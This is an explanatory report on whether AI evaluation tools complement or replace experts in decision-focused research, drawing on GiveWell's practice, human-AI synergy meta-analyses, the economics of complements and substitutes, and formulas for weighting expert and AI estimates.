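# AI tools and expert judgement in research for decisions: complements or substitutes

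## What it means for AI to complement or replace an expert

Decision-focused research is research meant to inform a specific choice, such as which programme to fund, which treatment a guideline should recommend or which of two conflicting studies to trust. Experts used to do nearly all of it, but AI evaluation tools now do parts of it. These tools are AI systems that rate, criticise, forecast or rank something an expert would otherwise assess.

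Whether AI tools replace experts or make them more valuable depends partly on whether the question is about performance or economics. The performance question is whether a person working with an AI decides better than either would alone. The economic question is whether, as AI gets better or cheaper, an hour of an expert's time becomes worth more or less, and whether organisations hire more experts or fewer. Better joint decisions do not guarantee that experts' time will become worth more or that organisations will hire more of them.

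### A funder and a health programme

One example is a funder deciding whether to pay for vitamin A supplements for young children in one country. The example follows the practice of GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches health and poverty programmes and directs donations to the most cost-effective ones, because GiveWell makes decisions of this kind and publishes its reasoning.

The work starts with choosing a question. The Unjournal, which commissions public expert evaluations of social science research, asks funders which open questions most affect their recommendations (*Pivotal questions*). It looks for questions with high "value of information", meaning those whose answers would most improve the decision. One example is how much a 16-week course of therapy from non-specialists raises people's happiness, compared with giving them the cost of the therapy in cash. GiveWell narrows its options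 by reviewing many programmes briefly and spending more time on the ones that look more promising (GiveWell, 2026).

Next, researchers gather evidence from published trials, a charity's monitoring data and accounts, conversations with its staff and outside experts, and often a site visit. Then they assess how credible each study is. The Unjournal recruits experts to evaluate roughly two to five papers for each question.

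Estimating effects turns the evidence into a number. GiveWell (2023) lists the main ingredients as the cost per person reached, the size of the underlying problem and the programme's effect on it. Suppose, using invented figures, that vitamin A supplements cost $2 per child per year, that 4 in every 1,000 children would otherwise die, and that trials show a 10% fall in deaths. Reaching 1,000 children costs $2,000 and averts 0.4 deaths, or $5,000 per death averted. Now suppose the trials took place where deficiency was far worse, and an expert judges that the effect here will be half as large. The cost per death averted doubles to $10,000. Much of the expert's contribution is making adjustments like this one and working out whether the children would have received supplements anyway.

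The funder must then weigh outcomes of different kinds. GiveWell has to compare averting a death with doubling someone's income and, in 2023, with treating clubfoot, a painful condition that limits movement. GiveWell (2023) acknowledged that the comparison with clubfoot has no "correct" numerical answer. Finally, the funder decides whether to fund the programme. GiveWell's threshold in 2023 was ten times the cost-effectiveness of giving cash to people in extreme poverty, though a strong track record or a worry about delivery could decide a close case.

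AI tools are being used or explored for most of these steps. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* describes how GiveWell tried using AI models in 2025 to find weaknesses in its research. For each topic, a model first compiled a 15-to-20-page overview of the academic literature. A model then used that overview and GiveWell's own reports to produce a list of criticisms. On water chlorination, one criticism was new to the team: floods fill water with suspended solids, which weaken chlorine, and according to the model none of the mortality trials took place in a year of severe flooding. GiveWell was also looking into AI for making quick cost estimates to help choose which programmes to investigate, vetting studies, forecasting how grants would turn out and drafting the public pages that explain them, but it did not list weighing a death against a doubled income among these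 uses.

Automation can go further in gathering and pooling evidence. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built AI agents that carry out a whole systematic review, from searching for experiments and screening abstracts to reading papers, extracting the numbers and combining them. By October 2026 the agents had gone through 15,495 records and kept 420 papers. The researchers wrote the eligibility rules beforehand and checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

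### How well the pair performs

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation from synergy. *Augmentation* means that the expert with AI does better than the expert alone. *Synergy* means that the expert with AI does better than both the expert alone and the AI alone.

Suppose the funder tests an expert, an AI tool and the two together on 100 past proposals whose results it now knows. The expert is right about whether the programme would clear the bar in 75 cases, the AI in 80 and the pair in 78. This is augmentation, because the pair did better than the expert alone, but not synergy, because the funder would have done better using the AI alone.

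An expert working with an AI can easily do better than the expert alone but worse than the AI alone. Suppose both judge the same 100 proposals. They are both right on 62 and both wrong on 7, only the expert is right on 13, and only the AI is right on 18. Alone, the expert gets 75 right and the AI gets 80. If the expert settles their 31 disagreements no better than a coin toss would, the pair gets about half of those right, for a total of 77 or 78. To achieve synergy, which means beating the AI's 80, the expert would have to settle at least 19 of the 31 correctly. Perfect choices would bring the total to 93.

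Experiments have found both synergy and augmentation without synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. The combination did better than people alone but worse than the AI, which is augmentation without synergy. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%, which is synergy because it did better than either alone. Across many experiments, the usual result is augmentation without synergy.

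The right measure depends on whether the funder could leave the decision to the AI. If legal, ethical or safety reasons prevent that, the expert will decide in any case, and augmentation is the relevant test. If the AI could decide alone, pairing it with an expert is hard to justify on accuracy when the pair does worse than the AI. But accuracy may be the wrong measure, because a simple count treats all mistakes alike, and turning down a programme that would have saved thousands of children is worse than funding a small one that does nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues note that an expert who prevents rare but very damaging errors may be worth keeping even when the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average.

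Researchers who study human-AI teams often use "complementarity" to mean synergy, which is different from what economists mean when they call two things complements. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the conditions under which teams outperform humans alone or AI alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines it formally as a team error smaller than the lower of the two solo errors. In the funder's case, the solo errors are 25 and 20 and the team's is 22, so the team does not achieve complementarity.

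### What an expert hour is worth

In economics, two inputs are *complements* when more of one raises the value of an additional unit of the other, and *substitutes* when it lowers that value. Suppose a research team with H hours of expert time and an amount A of AI produces output Q(H, A), such as the number of sound programme reviews it completes in a month. The marginal value of an expert hour is ∂Q/∂H, the output that one more hour adds. AI complements the expert if this value rises as A rises (∂²Q/∂H∂A > 0) and substitutes for the expert if it falls (∂²Q/∂H∂A < 0). Economists call inputs with a positive cross-derivative Edgeworth complements. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), whether AI and labour are Edgeworth complements depends on how easily AI can replace labour.

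Suppose ten expert hours yield 20 reviews without AI, and an eleventh hour would add 2. With AI, the same ten hours yield 40. If the eleventh hour now adds 4 reviews, AI complements the expert. If it adds only 1, because AI has already done most of what the expert would have done in that hour, AI substitutes for the expert. Output doubles in both cases, so you cannot tell from a rise in productivity alone whether AI is a complement or a substitute.

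Under another test, AI and experts are *gross complements* if cheaper AI raises the demand for experts and *gross substitutes* if it lowers it. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models labour markets in developing economies. In its model, the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between AI and workers when their relative price changes. Cheaper AI reduces the demand for labour if the elasticity is above 1 and increases it if the elasticity is below 1.

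The two tests can give different results. In the favourable case above, AI raises the yield of every expert hour from 2 reviews to 4. A funder that needs only 20 reviews a month will now buy 5 hours of expert time instead of 10. A funder with enough money to act on 60 reviews will buy 15. An expert hour is now equally productive for both funders, but the first has halved its demand for experts. The difference depends on how much more research each funder can use once research is cheap.

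### Synergy that does not pay

If the pair in the earlier example did slightly better and was right on 81 of the 100 proposals, it would have synergy, because it would beat both the expert alone (75) and the AI alone (80). We can also assume that a funder with neither an expert nor an AI would be right on 50, no better than a coin toss.

| Correct decisions out of 100 | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
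| Without expert | 50 | 80 |
| With expert | 75 | 81 |

The expert added 25 correct decisions before the AI was available and adds 1 now. The AI is therefore a strong substitute for the expert in the economic sense, even though the two together outperform either alone.

If the expert spends an hour on each proposal at $100 an hour, the bill is $10,000 in both cases. The expert used to add 25 correct decisions for that money, at $400 each, and now adds only one. A funder that loses $200,000 on a typical mistake should still keep the expert, but one that loses $3,000 should let the AI decide alone. Ferrario and colleagues similarly object that researchers usually measure complementarity in a way that counts a trivial gain the same as a large one and ignores the attention, time and training that went into it. They propose that researchers aim for "efficient complementarity", which weighs the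 gain against the resources used to achieve it.

### Replacement in one step, demand in another

Whether AI complements or replaces experts also depends on the step of research, because AI does not affect every step alike. Suppose a full review of a health programme takes 40 expert hours, 30 to gather the evidence and 10 to judge whether it applies in the country at hand. A funder that reviews ten programmes a year buys 400 hours. An AI tool then takes over all the gathering. If the funder still reviews ten programmes, it needs 100 hours, and most of its experts lose their work. If cheaper reviews lead it to take on 30 programmes, total hours still fall, to 300, but demand for the judging step triples. Beyond 40 programmes, the funder needs more expert time than it did before the AI.

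*The Last Ten Per Cent*, by the economist Gans, describes the same two possibilities for occupations in general. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, people will all move to the remaining 10%. Gans replies that this may happen, or there may be less work and fewer people doing it. Cash machines are a good reason not to decide too early which it will be. Macmillan's economics textbook, in *Alternative Input Combinations*, gives them as an example of capital that can substitute for bank tellers. Gans cites the tellers' later history as a reminder that reorganised work and growing demand often happen together.

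Automation can also raise the value of the remaining step without any change in demand, if the steps depend on one another. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies such jobs, building on Michael Kremer's older model in which one weak link reduces the value of the whole. Suppose a review is useful only if the evidence is complete and the judgement about local conditions is right, and that the two chances multiply. When the evidence is complete 60% of the time, an expert who improves the judgement from 70% to 80% reliable makes 6 more reviews in every 100 useful. Once an AI tool has made the evidence complete 90% of the time, the same improvement makes 9 more useful. The tool has replaced expert work in gathering evidence and made expert work in judging local conditions 50% more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb add that automation gives people more time for the remaining tasks, which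 they may then do better.

Links between steps can also favour replacing the expert. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several adjacent steps as one chain. It shows that a firm may do best to give AI even a step at which people have the advantage, if that step belongs to a chain.

A single tool can also substitute for one of a person's skills while making another more valuable. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models a person who improves a piece of work in rounds. In each round, the person spots something worth improving with probability γ and gains a net benefit M from improving it. The process ends when the person finds nothing more to improve, so its expected value is γM/(1 − γ). In the model, cognitive tools substitute for skill in carrying out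 improvements and raise M, which makes skill in spotting improvements more valuable. If M is 1, an analyst whose γ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.5 to the expected value of the work, and if M is 2, the same rise adds 1. The model also includes the skill of knowing what to do once the facts are known, which complements the tool only under certain conditions. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) had found much the same for prediction and judgement.

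GiveWell's staffing is consistent with the optimistic pattern. In May 2026, it reported in *How We're Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026* that its research team had doubled over several years to 60 people and that it planned to hire substantially more that year. It was also rolling out AI tools for literature reviews and trying them in vetting. By August, it was using an AI model, with human oversight, to catch errors in its cost-effectiveness calculations. Staff used to find these errors through tedious review, and GiveWell says the change has freed some of their time for other work. But GiveWell was hiring because it expected to give out much more money, with a target of at least $500 million in grants for 2026, and it might have hired as many researchers, or more, without AI.

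## What experiments find on average

Researchers were testing experts against mechanical methods long before AI evaluation tools existed. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois. For each offender, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and previous offences, experts considered good or bad signs. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

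In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the evidence in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines it. The statistical method did at least as well as the experts in essentially every study.

By 1996, Grove and Meehl had collected 136 studies comparing experts with formulas, on medical diagnosis, job performance, bankruptcy and other subjects. They counted one as better only if the gap was about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. Formulas did better in 64 studies, experts did better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. The experts never had less information than the formula, and in most of the studies they had all of its information and more. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove,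 Zald and colleagues, 2000), found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. A later review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), also found formulas somewhat more accurate.

Meehl allowed for one kind of exception, which became known as the broken-leg case. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but a clinician knows that he has just broken his leg, the clinician should overrule the formula. According to the Wikipedia article *Paul Meehl*, Meehl argued that mental health professionals rarely have evidence this clear. The 8 studies in which experts beat the formula offer little help in finding such cases, because they had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attributed these results to chance and to the experts' extra information.

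They also rejected the reply that the two methods complement each other. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant. But experts can still supply the evidence that a formula combines. In 1941 Wittman built a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It combined 30 ratings from social histories and psychiatric examinations. Many of the ratings relied on clinical judgement, and some were highly impressionistic. The scale was right for about 81% of 343 patients, and the psychiatrists' own predictions were right for about 45%.

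These studies compared experts with formulas, and most provide little evidence about experts who see the formula's answer before deciding. Two large analyses by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and, more recently, Harvard address that case.

### Two pooled analyses

Both are meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. Because one experiment may score accuracy and another the quality of an essay, the researchers convert each result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

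g = J × (average score of the pair − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. Suppose people working alone average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, and people with AI average 75.3. Without the correction, g is 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

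For augmentation, the baseline is people alone, and for synergy it is the better of people alone and the AI alone.

| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Vaccaro and colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Effect sizes against people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Average g (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes against the better of the two | 370 | 171 |
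| Average g (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The 2024 analysis covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In both analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but on average a person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. This shortfall looks larger in the 2026 analysis, but the intervals overlap so much that it may not have grown.

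The gain over people alone may be somewhat overstated. In both analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Neither analysis showed clear signs of this for synergy. Removing the 8 outliers among the 54 experiments that measured synergy shrinks the 2026 shortfall from −0.35 to −0.20, though it remains statistically significant.

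### How the 2026 analysis selects and codes studies

The 2026 results come from AutoAnalysis, the automated review pipeline described earlier. In June 2026 the researchers gave it 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. Whenever AutoAnalysis accepts a paper, it adds all papers citing or cited by that paper to the records. It repeats this citation search at each update.

An agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol screened the titles and abstracts of the 15,495 records and kept 2,403. A second agent, running GPT-6 Astra, read those papers in full and kept the 420 that met the eligibility rules. An eligible paper must report an original experiment that measured how well people did with and without generative AI. It must also be peer-reviewed, in English and detailed enough to calculate an effect size. It need not have tested the AI alone.

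The second agent then records the averages, standard deviations and numbers of participants, along with features such as the type of task and whether the AI explained its answers. It makes a separate record for each combination of experiment, condition and outcome, so one paper can supply many effect sizes. The statistical model allows for this by grouping effect sizes from the same experiment.

The researchers checked samples themselves and also had an agent from another model family, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, recheck 30 papers at each step. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions. The full-text disagreements were over papers it could not obtain. It found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

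These checks are reassuring but small. Although they found no errors in 30 papers, up to about one paper in ten could still contain errors. Missed studies are even harder to detect. The screening agent rejected about 13,100 records. If it wrongly rejected 1% of them, the analysis is missing about 130 eligible papers, but a random sample of 30 screening decisions would probably include none of them. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that models from different families may make similar mistakes.

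Tests of other automated systems give mixed evidence. *Automation of systematic reviews with large language models* (Bobrovitz, 2025) describes otto-SR, a system that found 96.7% of eligible studies in screening, compared with 81.7% for the usual process with two human reviewers. It also extracted data more accurately (93.1% compared with 79.7%). But *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (Macnamara, 2026) discusses a test of eight language models whose accuracy ranged from high to low depending on what they had to extract. Together, the models took less than an hour to do work that would take a person an estimated 6,500 hours or more.

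The overall averages deserve more trust than the findings about why results differ, because a sample size is usually printed in the paper, whereas an agent may have to infer from a description whether people and AI divided the work. The 2024 analysis, which people coded by hand, also supports the averages, since it found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies.

### Which side was better alone

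In a 2024 meta-analysis, the strongest predictor of synergy was whether people or the AI did better alone. The pair outperformed both when people were better (average g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (average g = −0.54). The AI was better in 249 of the 370 effect sizes, which helps explain the negative overall result.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The hotel-review and bird-picture experiments described earlier fit this explanation.

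Some of this pattern would appear even if people chose at random between the AI's answers and their own. Suppose one side gets 80 cases out of 100 right, the other gets 60, and the person settles every disagreement by tossing a coin. On average the pair gets 70 right, which is 10 more than the person would get alone if the AI is stronger, and 10 fewer if the person is. So augmentation where the AI is better does not show that people chose well. The gain of 0.46 where people were better is more impressive, because coin tosses could not have produced it.

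The 2026 results match only part of this. People again gained more from AI where the AI was stronger, but where people were stronger, people with AI did not outperform people alone by a wide margin. In those cases people alone are the baseline for both augmentation and synergy, so this is the same comparison that looked encouraging in 2024. A funder whose experts are still better than its AI tool therefore has less reason to expect a gain from combining them than it would have from the 2024 figures alone.

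The type of task also mattered in 2024. Pairs fell short in decision tasks, where people chose among options or gave a number (−0.27). They did better in creation tasks such as writing (0.19), although the 34 effect sizes were too few to rule out zero. Pairs did worst in tasks with a numerical answer (−0.81). These tasks resemble estimating a programme's effect or its cost per death averted, but they supplied only 24 effect sizes, and the AI alone was usually far ahead in them. In 2026 the AI's advantage over people was again concentrated in decision tasks, while the two did about equally well in creation tasks.

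In the 2024 analysis, synergy averaged −0.23 for both experts and non-experts, and explanations of the AI's answers made little difference. In the 2026 analysis, however, people gained more from AI when its answers came with explanations, and crowdworkers gained less than other participants. Results were better in both analyses when people and AI divided the work, but the 2024 figure rested on only four effect sizes. None of these comparisons shows cause and effect, since experiments that divide the work, for example, may differ in other ways too. The researchers also tested many features without correcting for the number of tests.

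### What the averages leave out

Results vary widely around these averages. I², which estimates the share of variation between results that reflects real differences and not chance, was 97.7% for synergy in 2024 and 93.8% in 2026. The 2024 estimates imply that the true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1 around their average of −0.23. If they follow a bell curve, about 42% of them were positive. Similarly, 140 of the 315 raw effect sizes (44%) from decision tasks scored on accuracy showed synergy. Separating cases by whether the human or the AI was better alone does not remove the variation, since I² was still 98.1% where the AI was better. The average shortfall is therefore a poor predictor for any particular funder, which would learn more by testing its own experts, its AI tool and the two together on past proposals.

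Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis also tested the AI alone, so the other 397 can show augmentation but cannot test for synergy. The 54 may be unusual, because researchers can test an AI alone only on tasks it can complete alone. The 2024 analysis likewise left out tasks that neither humans nor AI could do alone.

Another objection is that the evidence is out of date. Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis predate today's leading language models, and they often used simple classifiers (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*). Results had also seemed to be improving, with average synergy rising from −0.56 in studies published in 2020 to 0.11 in those from 2023. The 2026 analysis weakens both points, because it includes only generative AI and still finds a shortfall. But it cannot settle how well people do with the newest models, because experiments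 take time to run and pass peer review.

How people use the AI may matter more than its age. In many experiments, people see a fixed recommendation that they can only accept or reject. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 667 people who answered questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71% and Llama got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by an estimated 24 percentage points, to above the model's own score. Even working with Llama raised them by 16 points. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone.

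Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice with explanations. Participants gained almost entirely by following the AI when it was right, and on every question it got wrong, they did worse than people working alone. The original researchers had reported that people with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone. On the reasoning questions, which came from a law school admission test, the evidence no longer supported that result once the analysis accounted for the particular choice of questions. A funder could make the same mistake by testing a tool on a few dozen proposals and assuming the result will hold for the next batch.

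Conversation could plausibly produce synergy, but these were multiple-choice questions and both models are now old. Asking GPT-4o for help with a physics problem is also quite different from asking a much stronger model whether a health programme will work.

### Participants who could not learn

People may also do badly with AI because most experiments give them no chance to learn when to trust it. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical participant had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback.

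Average synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but this difference could easily be due to chance. When the AI also explained its answers, the averages were 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only if people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The figure of 0.30 rests on 24 effect sizes, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments randomly assigned feedback to participants, so the ones with feedback may have differed in other ways. The estimate could also be too low, because most papers included early cases in their averages, before participants had learned much. In three studies with data on individual cases, people learned to side with a better AI when they had useful information to learn from. This brings the pair's score closer to the AI's,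 but to beat the AI, people must also learn to spot its mistakes.

Even if feedback works, it may be hard to provide in decision-focused research. Berger and colleagues note that people learn well from quick, accurate feedback but badly when it is late or noisy. A participant labelling images can see the right answer within seconds, while a funder may wait years to learn whether a vitamin A programme reduced deaths, and may never find out what would have happened without it. The funder's experts could practise on past proposals with known results, as long as those results were not in the AI's training data.

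### Synergy as a score or as evidence

Ferrario and colleagues question whether synergy should be the standard. Nobody can calculate it until the right answers are known, so an expert cannot use it to decide whether to trust the AI on the proposal at hand. It also compares the pair only with the expert and the AI working alone. If an expert is right on 30 yes-or-no questions out of 100, the AI on 35 and the pair on 40, the pair has synergy but does worse than a coin toss. An overall gain can also hide losses for some groups. For example, a pair might assess urban programmes better than either side alone but rural ones worse.

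One proposal is to treat synergy as evidence that a human-AI pair's way of working is reliable, meaning that it usually gives good enough answers for the task. It draws on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A record of synergy is stronger evidence if the gains are large, lasting and achieved with few resources. Other evidence includes whether the method fits the scientific standards of its field and whether the organisation trains its staff, monitors errors and rechecks the process when the AI changes.

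On this view, a pair can be reliable without synergy. If the AI never makes a mistake, an expert who always follows it will also be right every time, but the pair can't do better than the AI alone. A donor or patient deciding whether to accept the pair's conclusion needs to know how reliable the pair is. A funder deciding whether the expert is worth paying for also needs to compare the pair with the AI alone.

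## When an expert knows something the AI does not

An expert who is less accurate than an AI can still improve its estimates if the expert has relevant information that the estimates do not already reflect. For example, an expert who misreads the trials of vitamin A may still add a lot by knowing that the district's health workers have not been paid since March. Another may know a great deal about vitamin A but add nothing, having read the same trials as the AI less carefully. The expert's estimate is useful to the funder if combining it with the AI's predicts the truth better than using the AI's alone.

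### How much weight the expert deserves

Suppose a funder wants to know how many of every 100 children in a programme would otherwise have gone without vitamin A. An expert estimates H and an AI estimates A. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning neither tends to be too high or too low overall. The typical error (the standard deviation of the errors) is sH for the expert and sA for the AI. The correlation between their errors, r, measures how much they tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same cases. It is 1 if their errors rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

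If the funder puts a weight w on the expert and 1 − w on the AI, the combined estimate is wH + (1 − w)A, and its average squared error is:

w²·sH² + (1 − w)²·sA² + 2w(1 − w)·r·sH·sA

To find the best weight, differentiate this with respect to w and set the result to zero:

2w·sH² − 2(1 − w)·sA² + 2(1 − 2w)·r·sH·sA = 0

Solving for w gives:

w = (sA² − r·sH·sA) / (sH² + sA² − 2r·sH·sA)

The table applies this to an expert whose typical error is 10 points.

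| AI's typical error | Error correlation | Best weight on the expert | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 3.98 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.39 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 7.9 |

When the AI's typical error is 8 points, the expert's judgement should get about a third of the weight, which reduces the error to 7.1. When the AI's typical error is 4 points, the same expert adds almost nothing. The correlation between the expert's errors and the AI's matters just as much. With the weaker AI, an expert whose errors are unrelated to the AI's reduces the error from 8 points to 6.2, while one who shares most of its mistakes barely helps.

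The weight reaches zero when r = sA/sH. This is the correlation that would result if an expert copied the AI's estimate and added random noise, because the expert's errors would then be the AI's errors plus that noise. An expert whose errors have this correlation with the AI's is no more useful to the funder than a noisy copy of the AI, however the expert arrived at the estimate.

If r is higher still, the best weight on the expert's estimate is negative. With an AI error of 2 and a correlation of 0.3, it is about −0.02. If the AI's estimate is 50 and the expert's is 60, the best combined estimate is 49.8, slightly below the AI's. The two share a source of error that affects the expert more, so a high estimate from the expert suggests that the AI's is a little too high as well. A funder should treat a small negative weight as zero, because a slight mistake in measuring r would change its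 sign.

A funder that doesn't know the best weight may average the two estimates equally. In this example, an equal average beats the AI alone only while the AI's typical error is above about 6.9. It reduces an error of 8 to 7.3 but raises an error of 4 to 5.9. These figures assume that somebody applies the weights mechanically, but experts who see an AI's answer often misjudge how far to trust it.

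### Where private information comes from

Much of an expert's private information comes from visiting places in person. A researcher who visits a clinic may find that the supplements on its shelves have expired. A charity may share unpublished monitoring data. Mothers may say they miss supplement distributions because they fall on market day.

Averaging the expert's estimate with the AI's is a poor way to use what the expert knows if the expert can tell the AI instead. Suppose the AI reads the published evidence with a typical error of 3 points but has no information about local conditions, which typically shift the true figure by 6 points. Its overall error is √(3² + 6²), or 6.7 points. The expert knows the effect of local conditions exactly but typically misreads the published evidence by 8 points. If these errors are unrelated, the best weighted average of the two estimates has an error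 of 5.1 points. If the expert instead describes the local conditions to the AI and it takes full account of them, its error falls to 3 points.

An expert who knows something the AI does not is more valuable as a source of evidence, like the psychiatrists whose ratings went into Wittman's scale, than as a second opinion. But some information is hard to pass on. An expert may distrust a charity's director without being able to explain why, or may have learned something in confidence.

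### Different mistakes from the same information

An expert and an AI can also make different mistakes when they have the same information, because they process it differently. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) studied this with 4,800 distorted images that people and image classifiers had to label. Its model assumes that the person and the classifier each have a hidden score for every possible label, that the correct label tends to score higher, and that their scores are correlated. The model estimates this correlation from images with known labels. For a new image, it combines their answers and confidence levels to work out which label is most probable.

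The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. As a result, a person and a machine often did better than two people or two machines. Beating two people is a stricter test than synergy, since two people usually do better than one. But when the machine was a weak classifier, adding a second person was sometimes better than adding the machine. As in the averaging formula, a higher correlation (r) makes the pair less accurate only while r is below the ratio of the weaker side's ability to the stronger side's.

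*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested neuroscience experts and three Llama 2 language models on a task closer to research. They had to pick the real abstract from two versions, one of which had altered results. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts. The researchers then combined answers within teams, using a formula that gave more weight to a team member's more confident answers. Adding a human expert improved every team of one, two or three models, and a model gained more from a human partner than from another model.

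The gain depended on using each member's confidence. When the researchers ignored it, teams with a human no longer did reliably better than teams of models. The averaging formula gives an expert the same weight in every case, but experts know more about some cases than others. If they are more confident when they are more likely to be right, weighting their judgements by confidence gives them more influence in those cases.

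These results may not hold for current models. Yáñez and colleagues chose models and test questions for which the gap between humans and AI was small, because a human partner might add nothing to a much better AI. Llama 2 is also now far behind the best models.

### When nobody knows how good each source is

To calculate the best weight, a funder must estimate the size of the expert's errors (sH), the size of the AI's errors (sA) and the correlation between them (r) from past cases with known outcomes, which are scarce. If a funder measures a correlation of 0.3 across 30 cases, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.6. With an AI error of 4 and an expert error of 10, the best weight on the expert could then be anywhere from 0.15 down to −0.12.

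Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analyse a version of this problem in which people know how accurate their own forecasts are but not how accurate the AI's are. For example, a scientist can easily ask a language model to forecast a thousand experiments and see how often its forecasts resemble their own, but has to run the experiments to find out which forecasts were right. Byun and Wilder ask when there is a safe rule for using the AI. A safe rule never does worse on average than ignoring the AI, across the range of AI accuracy the person considers plausible, and sometimes does better.

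If the two sets of errors are unrelated or negatively correlated, and the AI's forecasts have at least a minimum positive relationship with the truth, a safe rule exists. The rule moves the person's forecast a little in the direction of the part of the AI's forecast that the person's own forecast would not have predicted.

Positively correlated errors make this harder. If the person and the AI tend to overestimate the same programmes, a high forecast from the AI may be a sign that the person's own forecast is already too high. Moving towards the AI would then make it worse. Byun and Wilder show exactly how much shared error is tolerable. Let γ be the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, δ the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and v the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error. A safe rule that moves towards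 the AI exists if and only if:

γ < δ·v

The shared error must be less than a quarter of δ for an excellent forecaster with v = 0.25, but can be up to three quarters of δ for a poor one with v = 0.75. The better the forecaster, the less shared error it takes to make the AI's help unsafe. When errors are positively correlated, the AI is therefore easiest to justify where people are weak, which Byun and Wilder interpret as a move towards automation. The same algebra applies to a funder that knows its AI's record and is deciding whether to listen to a new expert.

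This difficulty arises only because people don't know how good the AI is. If they knew, they could benefit from any AI forecast that contained new information, even if its errors were positively correlated with their own.

Byun and Wilder then measured error correlations in two sets of real forecasts. On 181 questions about future events from ForecastBench, expert forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.96 with GPT-5's. In predictions of the effects found in 43 social science survey experiments, people's errors had a correlation of 0.22 with GPT-5-mini's.

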